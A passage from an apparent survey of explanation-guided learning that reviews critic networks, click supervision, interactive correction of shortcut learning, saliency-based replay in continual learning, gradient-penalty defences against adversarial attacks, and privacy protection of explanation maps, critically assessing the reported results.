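The positive pairs have a different weakness, which is that a map can be perfectly consistent while highlighting a shortcut. Shifting an X-ray, for example, also shifts the hospital's tag. The negatives discourage maps that highlight the tag only if the tag makes the maps of different images similar. The method relies on a rule about how explanations should behave, and a map that highlights a shortcut can satisfy that rule as well as one that highlights the right evidence.

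### A second model as critic

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps a second network with the task, as *Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) does. In the simplest version, a learner classifies images and produces an attribution map for each one, and the second network, called the critic, tries to classify each image from its map alone. The critic's label loss serves as the learner's explanation loss, which trains the learner to produce maps that reveal the class.

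They tested this on Decoy MNIST, where the shade of a corner square reveals the digit, and on coloured digits, where the colour reveals it. They trained the critic either on images with the same shortcut or on a separate set without it. In the second case, the unguided network received those clean images as ordinary training data. The table gives accuracy in percent on test images without the shortcut, averaged over five runs.

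| Shortcut | Critic's images | Labels only | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | With shortcut | 63.5 | 79.0 |
| Corner square | Without shortcut | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| Colour | With shortcut | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Colour | Without shortcut | 87.2 | 46.0 |

The first row is impressive because neither network saw a clean image. A likely explanation is that a map highlighting the strokes shows the digit's shape, while a map highlighting the square shows where it is but not its shade, so it gives the critic little help in identifying the digit. With coloured digits, the strokes light up whether the learner uses their colour or their shape, so the critic can identify the digit either way and its feedback can't correct the learner. Stammer and colleagues give the same reason for this failure, which halved accuracy in the last row.

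The maps became more faithful on ordinary digits. The comprehensiveness score rose from −1.3 to 16.5 points, and the sufficiency score fell from 23.1 to −0.2.

The researchers trained a linear model to predict the correct class from the learner's maps. It was 99.9% accurate on chest X-rays, although the learner itself classified only 63.4% of test X-rays correctly. The maps evidently contained information about the correct class that the learner's own predictions lacked. This could happen if the maps were computed for the correct class or for images already used in training. A map can then encode the label, like the punctuation marks that a selector could extract from film reviews.

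Random feedback from the critic gave 93.1% accuracy on 3,000 ordinary digits, compared with 93.8% without a critic and 94.3% with a working one. The difference supports the method, but it is barely larger than the variation between runs. Testing random feedback on the decoy digits would be more informative, since the gain there was 15 points.

The critic can also be a language model. In a version for visual question answering, a vision-language model answers a question, then writes several possible reasons for its answer. A pretrained language model ranks the reasons, and the vision-language model trains on both the correct answer and the top-ranked reason. In a single run, this method reached 85.73% accuracy, compared with 85.05% for ordinary fine-tuning.

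No person writes or checks these reasons, which saves the cost of annotation, but the reasons depend on what the language model learned in pretraining. A language model without vision can predict that a banana is plausibly yellow, but it can't detect that the banana in the photograph is green. Answer accuracy doesn't measure how often the top-ranked reason is wrong, so a person would have to check a sample against the photographs. The same applies to the PaLM reasons that Hsieh and colleagues used to train smaller models.

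Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, use the second model as a bad example. A "student" network trains normally and is likely to learn the shortcut. A "teacher" trains on the same batches with the loss

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{pred}}+(1-\lambda)\,\big\lVert N(-g_s)-N(g_t)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $g_s$ and $g_t$ are the gradients of the two networks' outputs, and $N$ scales each so that its largest absolute value is 1. The second term is small when the two gradients are opposites. Mitchell and colleagues state their assumption openly: the shortcut must be easier to learn than the task, so that the student learns the shortcut first.

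The penalty can be lower for a teacher that reverses the shortcut than for one that ignores it, although opposite gradients are not quite what the method needs. If a student has weights of 1 on the right evidence and 3 on the shortcut, the penalty is 4.4 for a teacher with the same weights, 2.8 for one that ignores the shortcut (weights of 1 and 0), and only 0.4 for one that reverses it (weights of 1 and −3). The label loss has to stop the teacher from reversing the shortcut.

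In practice, the teacher does not seem to reverse the shortcut, which would have made accuracy much higher on birds with the wrong background than on the others. On Waterbirds, with a ResNet-50, the method reached 89.0% on the worst group and 89.6% on average. The paper compares the worst-group result with 60.0% for ordinary training, matching a figure from earlier work. However, Mitchell and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, which can improve robustness by itself. When they trained the whole network from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 50.7%, about what guessing would give, compared with 23.5% for ordinary training.

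When the training digits had colours that gave away the label, guidance raised accuracy on normal digits from 21% to 40%. When the training digits were normal and had no shortcut, guidance lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, so correcting a student model that was already good did little harm in that case.

The method still needs some annotation. Mitchell and colleagues chose the loss weight and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, and measuring that accuracy requires someone to record each bird's background. They acknowledge this in one passage, but elsewhere claim to use no group labels in training or validation.

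### Clicks left over from labelling

Image datasets usually keep the labels people assign but not the clicks and mouse movements they make while labeling. For ImageNet, workers looked at a grid of photographs and clicked on the ones that showed a given object, and they tended to click on the object itself. For COCO, workers dragged an icon for each kind of object onto the photograph. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) recreated both procedures and recorded the clicks and mouse movements.

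The final clicks fell inside the object's box 82.9% of the time on ImageNet, and the icons landed on the object 92.3% of the time on COCO. Unlike the other substitutes, these traces reflect a person's knowledge of where the object is.

Han and colleagues gave the network a small extra output, used only in training, that predicts the click's coordinates. The clicks therefore supervise an output rather than an attribution. The researchers also trained networks to predict random points, to separate the benefit of the location from the benefit of an extra task. The table gives results for a ResNet50. The background gap is the accuracy lost when an object's background comes from a random class instead of the object's own. The COCO column gives mean average precision, which is higher when images that contain an object are ranked above those that don't.

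| Extra target | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy, objects in unusual positions | Background gap | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 31.9 | 6.3 | 73.0 |
| Random points | 77.3 | 31.5 | 5.9 | 73.6 |
| Real clicks or icons | 77.5 | 33.5 | 5.6 | 74.2 |

The gains are small, and random points account for half of the COCO gain and more than half of the reduction in the background gap. But only real clicks improved accuracy on objects in unusual positions. Larger models could gain more. ViT-B, a vision transformer, improved from 81.6% to 82.5% on ImageNet and from 26.1% to 31.1% on a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

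Mouse traces are free only if a project records them while labelling. Han and colleagues had to pay about \$24,000 to repeat the ImageNet labelling with one worker per image, or roughly two cents an image, and \$10,000 for COCO. Using about ten workers per image, as the original procedure did, would have cost ten times as much but given several clicks to compare. Recording mouse movements can also reveal private information about workers, so Han and colleagues urge projects to ask for consent where appropriate.

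A click identifies the object but doesn't indicate which part of it matters. It can help a network separate a bird from the water behind it, but it can't show that a plaster touching a skin lesion is irrelevant.

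## Correcting a model in rounds: interactive, active and continual learning

A person who can't predict what a network will get wrong can let it train first, inspect its explanations and correct only the faults that appear. Researchers call this explanatory interactive learning. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used it in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* to correct a network that diagnosed a leaf disease from the wrong part of the picture.

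### Sugar-beet leaves on agar

The disease was Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal infection of sugar beet. The researchers cut discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed most of them on five consecutive days. This gave 2,410 samples, 1,906 of them from infected plants. About half of the infected samples had visible spots. The hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of light, including some that people can't see. All the images of a given disc went into the same set, either training or test, so a network could not succeed by recognizing individual leaves.

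The correction took four steps:

1. The researchers trained a convolutional network in the usual way. It reached a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, of 99%. They found this suspicious for such a difficult task.
2. They drew Grad-CAM maps and grouped similar ones. For healthy samples, the maps highlighted the leaf. For infected samples, they highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.
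3. A plant physiologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image.
4. They trained the network again from the same initial values, this time with a gradient penalty on the background. They applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

They had no test images without the shortcut, so they made some by replacing everything around the leaf with a uniform background. The table gives balanced accuracy over five splits of the data.

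| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average background of the training images | 81% | 87% |
| Average of whole training images, leaf included | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better on both altered sets, and its maps now highlighted the leaf, often the spots. It gained 6 points with one replacement background and 32 with the other. It also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, which should not happen to a network that ignores the background. It may still have used the agar, or the artificial images may have disturbed it. Features at the last layer combine information from a wide area, so a feature on the leaf can still carry information about the agar beside it.

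A second network, which received only three visible colours, was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, but Schramowski and colleagues could not get acceptable maps in every split, despite trying penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000. A correction can only succeed if the input contains better evidence for the network to use, and they suggest that the leaf tissue contains less usable information in visible light.

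The physiologist's rule was easy to apply because a program could find the leaf in every image. The same masks could have blanked out the agar before training. Schramowski and colleagues argue that interaction has an advantage over such preprocessing because experts needn't know the right evidence beforehand. They can look at what the network uses and reject what is clearly wrong.

### Choosing what to ask

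Most faults don't come with a rule that covers every image, so someone has to look at examples one at a time. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, combined this inspection with active learning in a procedure called CAIPI. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, typically one on which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME produces an explanation of the prediction.
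3. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, the person corrects only the label. If the label is right but the explanation isn't, the person marks the words or pixels that it wrongly presents as relevant.
4. For each marked part, the program makes $c$ copies of the example in which only that part changes. The copies keep the label.
5. The program adds the example and its copies to the training data and fits the model again.

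The copies make ordinary label training sensitive to the shortcut. In the logistic model from earlier, the second input is a shortcut, and the weights $(1,3)$ and $(4,0)$ both give the input $(1,1)$ a probability of 0.982. Reversing the shortcut produces the copy $(1,-1)$. On this copy, the weights $(1,3)$ give the right class a probability of only 0.12, for a label loss of 2.13, while $(4,0)$ still gives 0.982, for a loss of 0.018. The method doesn't require differentiating an explanation, so it also works with models that have no gradients, such as decision trees.

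Teso and Kersting tested the copies on a version of Decoy MNIST with clothes instead of digits, where the corner square indicates the class only in training. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy of each training image. Three copies gave 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. However, they corrected every training image in advance and did not select examples, so the experiment does not test the procedure in rounds.

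They tested the full loop on smaller problems. In one problem, two rules fitted the training images equally well, and the simulated corrections favoured one of them. A linear classifier that spreads its weight over many features hardly changed, while one that tends to use few features moved clearly towards the favoured rule. The simulated annotators marked every wrongly highlighted part and no relevant ones, but people can't be expected to be that accurate.

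### Mistakes that never come up

CAIPI relies on the model's uncertainty to choose examples, but a model can be confidently wrong. It then has no reason to ask about those cases, and the user doesn't see them. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call the resulting false impression narrative bias and define it as

$$\text{NB}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(x_t)-R_T$$

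where $L_t(x_t)$ is the model's loss on the example shown in round $t$, and $R_T$ is the final model's expected loss on all data. If the examples shown have an average loss of 0.1 and the true figure is 0.4, the bias is −0.3, and the model looks better than it is. In their experiments, they replace losses with F1 scores, which reverses the sign, so a positive value means that the examples oversell the model.

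One illustration of the problem uses 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a grid. Most of an active learner's first 140 queries were for points in red clusters it had already found. It missed many of the other red clusters and labelled them blue with high confidence.

Their remedy is to let the user choose the examples. In each round, the program summarizes the whole classifier as a decision tree and presents the tree as a list of rules, usually 5 to 30. One rule, from a hepatitis dataset, predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose alkaline phosphate level is above 73. A doctor who doubts the rule can supply a patient who contradicts it, and the program retrains the classifier with that patient included. An earlier paper, *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020), describes the same loop and points out that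 clearly wrong rules make counterexamples easier to think of.

The table compares the F1 scores, averaged over 100 rounds, of classifiers trained in different ways. "Balanced" means the user supplies random examples of both classes without seeing any rules. For the last row, the researchers flipped the labels in ten small clusters to create confident mistakes.

| Data | Most uncertain examples | Uncertain and typical examples | Balanced | Counterexamples to rules |
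|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red clusters | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Wine | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Phoneme | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Banknote, flipped clusters | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The method clearly helped on the problem that inspired it. It was best or tied for best on eight of the 15 real datasets and on seven of the versions with flipped clusters. These results don't support the paper's claim that it matches or beats its competitors on all of them.

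The evidence that the method removes narrative bias is weaker still. On the Australian dataset, for example, the classifier had an F1 of 0.83 and a bias of −0.83, so its F1 on the examples shown was zero. That follows from the set-up, because the simulated user always picked a mistake if any rule covered one. A person who saw only these examples would think the classifier useless. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that the score means something different for their method, since the user also sees the rules, but then the score can't show whether a real user would judge the classifier accurately.

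Active learning can also make a model look worse than it is. Asking about the most uncertain examples did so on 12 of the 15 unaltered real datasets, as one would expect, since a model usually errs most where it is unsure. The risk of making a model look better than it is arises mainly when the data contain groups of examples that it gets wrong with confidence, and the people who most need to know about these groups are unaware of them.

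The simulated user also knew every correct label, so it could calculate which rule was worst. Performance changed little when the researchers made this user less attentive, so that it chose the worst rule only 50 to 80% of the time. A real expert has the harder job of recognizing a bad rule. Popordanoska and colleagues recommend using the rules alongside ordinary questions, for example at intervals, because reading rules takes time and effort.

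### Remembering old evidence

A model that stays in use also has to learn new tasks, and training on a new task can overwrite what a network learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual defence is replay, which stores a few old examples and mixes them into later training. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, store an explanation with each example and penalize any change in it:

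$$L_{\text{drift}}=\mathbb E_{(x,\hat s)}\,\big\lVert g(f,x)-\hat s\big\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is a stored image, $\hat s$ is the map the network produced when it first learned the task, and $g(f,x)$ is the map it produces now. If the stored map gives two regions scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and the current map gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.5.

The maps take very little memory. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet18 has 7 by 7 values and occupies 196 bytes, so maps for 2,000 photographs need about 0.4 megabytes. A map with a score for every pixel would take a third as much space as the photograph.

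The table shows accuracy on all classes after the last task, without and with the drift loss, averaged over three runs. The stronger methods are iTAML in the first three rows and TOPIC for the birds. The memory held 2,000 images, except for the birds, where it held four photographs of each of the first 100 species and one of each later species.

| Data | Tasks | Plain replay | Stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|
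| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 10 | 38.1 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 30.2 → 31.2 | 66.0 → 71.8 |
| ImageNet100 | 10 | 50.1 → 55.1 | 89.8 → 91.9 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 11 | 19.8 → 23.6 | 26.2 → 29.2 |

These gains would be impressive for 196 bytes per image, but some of the figures are strangely regular. On CIFAR-100, the paper reports the accuracy of plain replay to a tenth of a percentage point after each of 28 later tasks, counted across two versions of the experiment. All 28 gains over plain replay are whole numbers of points, when about three would be expected by chance. On the bird dataset, the gain is 3.8 or 3.9 points after every later task, although each accuracy varied by 0.6 to 1.1 points between runs. Without an explanation for this pattern, the exact size of the gains deserves little weight.

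Saha and Roy (2021), in *Saliency Guided Experience Packing for Replay in Continual Learning*, later found no benefit from the method over ordinary replay. On the same bird collection, with room for two photographs per species, it reached 67.1%, while one of the simplest forms of replay reached 68.3%. In their test, unlike the original, the network saw each new training image only once and was told which task a test image belonged to. The drift loss may need longer training to help.

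The maps did improve. With plain replay, the share whose highest point lay on the bird rose from 54.0% to 58.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this with Grad-CAM, the method they had supervised, so the result doesn't show whether the network relied more on the bird.

The stored maps also come from the network, not a person. If the leaf network had learned to use the agar, the drift loss would have trained it to keep using it. A project that combines human corrections with this kind of replay therefore has to replace the stored maps after every correction.

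### Storing only the important part

Saha and Roy use the maps to decide what to store. Their method cuts out the most important square of each image, so that several squares fit in the memory of one photograph. If each class has room for $n$ photographs and the method stores $k$ patches, an image of width $W$ gives patches of width

$$W_p=\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\;W$$

Four patches, each half as wide as the original photograph, fit in the space needed to store one photograph. The method takes each patch from the area with the highest average Grad-CAM score and prioritizes patches that the network still classifies correctly on their own. During replay, it puts the patch back in its original position and fills the rest of the image with zeros.

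The table gives average accuracy in percent over 17 tasks, with storage for one photograph per class. That is 85 photographs for CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, and 170 for the bird dataset.

| What the memory holds | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 56.2 | 49.0 | 65.0 |
| Random patches | 53.6 | 49.5 | 67.4 |
| Shrunken photographs | 56.7 | 49.6 | 69.6 |
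| Patches chosen with Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |

The controls make this result easier to interpret than the previous one. On the birds, the chosen patches beat whole photographs by 7.1 points, but shrinking the photographs so that more fit in memory gave 4.6 of those points. The explanations account for the remaining 2.5, and for about the same margin on miniImageNet. The comparison with Ebrahimi and colleagues' method, which reached 62.9% with the same memory, is less informative because that method stored whole photographs.

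Training took up to 30% longer than with ordinary replay. When Saha and Roy didn't tell the network which task a test image came from, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 13.7% with room to store 1,000 images, though still 3 points higher than the best competitor's.

Storing a patch cut from the image reinforces a shortcut even more than storing the map. If the network recognizes a horse by a photographer's tag, the stored patch may contain only the tag, and the horse itself is then missing from later training.

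### Starting again or continuing

After a correction, researchers can train a new network from scratch or continue training the old one. Schramowski and colleagues trained from scratch, and the corrected network needed 200 to 280 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the original. That much training is practical for one correction but not for a hundred. Popordanoska and colleagues could refit their classifiers in each of 100 rounds because their models and training sets were small.

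Continuing to train a model takes much less compute than starting over, and two more passes were enough to repair Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier. But longer fine-tuning can cause forgetting, as it did with MaskTune, and if a network already relies on the shortcut, further training may change its explanation map more easily than its decision.

Starting again with a new network can also make earlier corrections less useful. In CAIPI, people mark only the irrelevant parts that the current explanation highlights. The new network may pick up a different shortcut that those explanations did not show, so people need to inspect it again. The physiologist's rule carries over better because it excludes everything outside the leaf.

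A fair comparison would give both networks the same correction and test them on the older tasks and on images where the shortcut is reversed. It would also need a third network that continues training for just as long without the correction, since extra training alone can improve a network. The leaf study compared the corrected network only with the original, so it can't show which way of applying the correction is better.

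### What people notice

The user studies that accompany this work measure trust rather than the quality of feedback. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a model learning to classify tiny black-and-white images by a rule the students already knew. Six students believed the model had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations, 11 when the explanations came to match the rule, and two when the explanations did not. The model's predictions were the same in all three cases.

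Schramowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with 106 people, each of whom saw only one version. As the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, trust rose among people who saw correct explanations or none, but not among those who saw wrong ones. Overall, trust was not significantly higher with correct explanations than with none.

People can therefore spot a wrong explanation when they know the rule and the image has nine pixels, but in both studies they only watched while someone else supplied the labels. Adebayo and colleagues' participants missed shortcuts, and Zaidan and colleagues' annotators gave contradictory highlights. These findings suggest that tests using simulated users with perfect corrections overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

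The leaf study avoided much of this difficulty because its expert had to make only one, fairly obvious judgement. Schramowski and colleagues admit that even scientists don't always know the right reasons for a prediction. They call for research on how wrong feedback affects a model, including feedback falsified on purpose.

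## Adversarial attacks on predictions and explanations

An attacker can tamper with a model's inputs as well as its feedback. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to people, chosen to change the model's output. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked an image classifier that was 84% accurate on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0% even when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the range from black to white. This limit, written $\varepsilon$, is the strength of the attack.

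### Penalizing the whole gradient

For a small change $d$, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times $d$:

$$L(x+d)\approx L(x)+\nabla_xL\cdot d,\qquad \max_{|d_i|\le\varepsilon}\nabla_xL\cdot d=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training that shrinks the gradient therefore limits how much the attack can raise the loss, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the approximation to hold. This training needs no rationale, so it is a form of explanation regularization.

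Resistance to attack differs from robustness to shortcuts. In the earlier logistic model, the weights $(1,3)$ rely on the shortcut and $(4,0)$ ignore it. For the input $(1,1)$, an attacker who lowers both coordinates by $\varepsilon$ reduces the logit from 4 to $4-4\varepsilon$ with either set of weights, so both predictions flip once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1.

A small gradient can also make a model seem more robust than it is. As before, doubling the weights from $(1,3)$ to $(2,6)$ shrinks the loss gradient because the model grows more confident, but the attacker still needs the same change to flip the prediction.

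Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the gradient penalty as a defence. Drucker and Le Cun had proposed it in 1992 for other purposes. It resembles the right-for-the-right-reasons loss with every pixel marked as irrelevant, but it penalizes the gradient of the ordinary label loss, which worked slightly better than summing over classes.

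The experiments used small convolutional networks and three sets of small images, including MNIST and photographed house numbers. They compared the gradient penalty mainly with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked versions of the training images, here made with FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.3$. Against attacks designed to fool a different network, adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at strengths up to 0.3, and the gradient penalty generally did better above that. On MNIST, however, a change of 0.3 is visible, since it is almost a third of the range from black to white.

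The penalty was less effective against attackers who know the network's parameters. Ross and Doshi-Velez write that their networks "seem vulnerable" to such attacks. They had chosen the penalty weight based on accuracy on transferred attacks.

They argue that the penalty made the remaining mistakes more reasonable. Eleven people looked at digits that attackers had altered until the network gave the wrong answer the attackers had chosen. On MNIST, people agreed with that answer for 16.4% of the images made against penalized networks and 2.0% of those made against undefended ones. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small, its tests for unreasonable mistakes gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, and it didn't include adversarially trained networks.

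### Later and stronger tests

A defence can appear to work because the attack can't find a useful gradient, even though a damaging perturbation exists. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) checked its gradient penalty for this problem using attacks that don't rely on gradients, and found no sign of it. Adversarial training was about 5% more robust than the penalty but took more than twice as long.

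Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a harder test on ImageNet with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some with full access to the network and some without. They penalized the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, the same quantity as in the formula above. The network was a pretrained Swin transformer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
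|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The old idea performed much better than its reputation suggested. It came within five points of the best method at the time, using 63% of the computation. Both defences lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than six points, and both still failed on over 40% of images at the highest attack strength. AutoAttack also doesn't rule out the existence of a better attack.

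The effect of the gradient penalty depends on the type of network. Many convolutional networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so their slope jumps at zero. A small gradient at a training image therefore doesn't guarantee a small gradient at nearby images. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, its accuracy on unmodified images fell sharply and its robustness barely improved. After they replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones, the penalty gave almost the same accuracy as adversarial training on both unmodified and attacked images.

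They also trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in an image, without penalizing gradient size, and this alone made the networks considerably more robust. This is the closest of these defences to explanation supervision, since it gives the attribution a target. But the target comes from the image, not from a person, so it also includes the edges of irrelevant objects, such as a plaster beside a skin lesion.

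### Keeping the map stable

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, penalized changes in the explanation instead. They used class activation maps, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM whose values add up to the class's score, apart from a scaling factor. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and an attacked copy $x'$ that the network assigns to class $y'$, they measure how far the maps $I$ of both classes move:

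$$D=\tfrac12\Big(\lVert I(x,y)-I(x',y)\rVert_1+\lVert I(x,y')-I(x',y')\rVert_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. The inequality holds for every successful attack, because a score can't change unless its map does. Suppose a photograph scores 5 for "monkey" and 1 for "fish", and an attack changes the scores to 3 and 3.1. The monkey map must have changed by at least 2 in total and the fish map by at least 2.1, so $D$ is at least 2.05, just above the bound of 2. If training could keep $D$ below 2 for every allowed perturbation, none of them could change the prediction from "monkey" to "fish".

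The class an attacker will choose is unknown during training, so the method weights the maps of all the wrong classes by their predicted probabilities. In the version shown below, each training step finds a perturbation that raises the label loss, then penalizes the resulting change in the maps. The last column adds adversarial training. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), took 200 small steps instead of FGSM's single large one. Accuracies are percentages on 200 test images, and training used perturbation strengths of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

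| Data and attack | Labels only | Adversarial training | Stable maps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 100.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 76.5 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 10/255 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 28.5 |

On MNIST, stable maps helped mainly against attacks stronger than those used in training, where adversarial training collapsed. On CIFAR-10, they helped even at the training strength, by 12 points, or 24 images. In another version of the method, penalizing both classes instead of only the true class raised accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$ from 12.5% to 79.0%.

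Boopathy and colleagues also report that, on a reduced version of ImageNet, training for stable maps gave much higher accuracy than adversarial training under attacks of strength 8/255 (26.5% against 7.0%). But they had trained both networks for a strength of 0.003, about a tenth of that, and accuracy on unaltered images was lower with stable maps (65.5%) than with adversarial training (79.0%).

They checked that stronger attacks and attacks with more steps did more damage, as they should if the gradients aren't misleading. The check is reasonable, but the accuracies in the table come from PGD alone, and a broader set of attacks such as AutoAttack could well lower them.

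### Looking for attacks in the map

Gao and colleagues suggest that if a successful attack has to change the explanation map, the map might reveal the attack. They report no experiment that tests this.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether an attack that fools a classifier must also change its explanation map. Some found that attacks change the map markedly, while others found that an attacker could keep it nearly intact with little extra effort. Boopathy and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the studies measured the change, because the attacks that seemed to leave the map intact had preserved it for only one class. In their example, an attack made a classifier label a monkey as a fish, and keeping the monkey map stable left the fish map very different.

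Their inequality still doesn't provide a way to detect attacks. It limits the total numerical change, but software usually rescales a heat map to its own maximum before drawing it. If an attack shrank every value in the monkey map by the same proportion, reducing the total from 5 to 3, the picture would look the same.

The measure also compares the attacked image with the original, which someone who receives only the attacked image doesn't have. A detector could instead compare the image's map with typical maps for the predicted class, but an unaltered image of a monkey in an unusual position would also produce an unusual map. Gao and colleagues are therefore right to ask for additional signals.

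### Altering the explanation

An attacker can also target the explanation. Boopathy and colleagues searched for perturbations that change the explanation map as much as possible, then calculated the rank correlation between the original and altered maps. A correlation of 1 means that the pixels keep their order of importance.

| Data and attack | Labels only | Adversarial training | Stable maps |
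|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Reduced ImageNet, ε = 8/255 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Unprotected maps on MNIST lost all resemblance to the originals, while both defences preserved them fairly well up to the training strength.

Changing the network is another way to alter a map, and Srinivas and Fleuret's algebra shows that this needn't change any prediction.

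Attacks on explanations matter for explanation-guided learning because an explanation loss uses the map as evidence of what the network relies on. Suppose someone perturbs leaf photographs so that the map highlights the leaf, although the network still relies on the agar. The loss would be low, and a plant physiologist who inspected the maps would see nothing to correct.

Computing the explanation loss on perturbed copies of an input as well as the original would make the explanation map harder to attack, but a stable map can still highlight a shortcut. Boopathy and colleagues used no human rationales, so their experiments do not show how well maps trained to match rationales would withstand such attacks.

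### Reconstructing private inputs

Explanations can also compromise privacy. In a model inversion attack, someone tries to reconstruct an input, such as a face, from the model's output. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that their attack was 2.4 times as successful with explanations as with predictions alone, measured by how often another classifier recognized the reconstructed images.

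Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations*, protect the map by adding noise to it before release. They train two networks in turn. One tries to reconstruct the image $x$ from the prediction and the map. The other turns the original map $e$ into a noisy map $\hat e$ by minimizing

$$\text{MSE}(e,\hat e)-\lambda\,\text{MSE}(x,\hat x)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction from the noisy map. The first term keeps the released map close to the original, and the second rewards a bad reconstruction. The classifier itself doesn't change, so its predictions stay equally accurate.

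The test used photographs of 1,000 celebrities. The attacker intercepts the predictions and maps but not the photographs, and trains a reconstruction network on similar faces with equally noisy maps. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person. When the attacker had only the predictions, the classifier matched 2.2%. The random noise was as large on average as the learned noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.

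| Explanation | No protection | Random noise | Learned noise | Similarity of noisy map to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 10.0 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.0 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| LRP | 21.5 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 0.67 |

Learned noise removed most of the additional leakage and worked far better than random noise. It also hid personal details. Classifiers for eight attributes, such as hats and earrings, had an average F1 of 0.77 on unprotected reconstructions and 0.30 on protected ones.

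When the attacker had to train on a different collection of faces, the share of LRP reconstructions matched to the right person fell from 20.9% to 0.1%. The 0.1% figure overstates the protection from adding noise to the explanation, because the same attacker could ignore the noisy map and reconstruct the face from the prediction alone, which succeeded for 1.7% of images.

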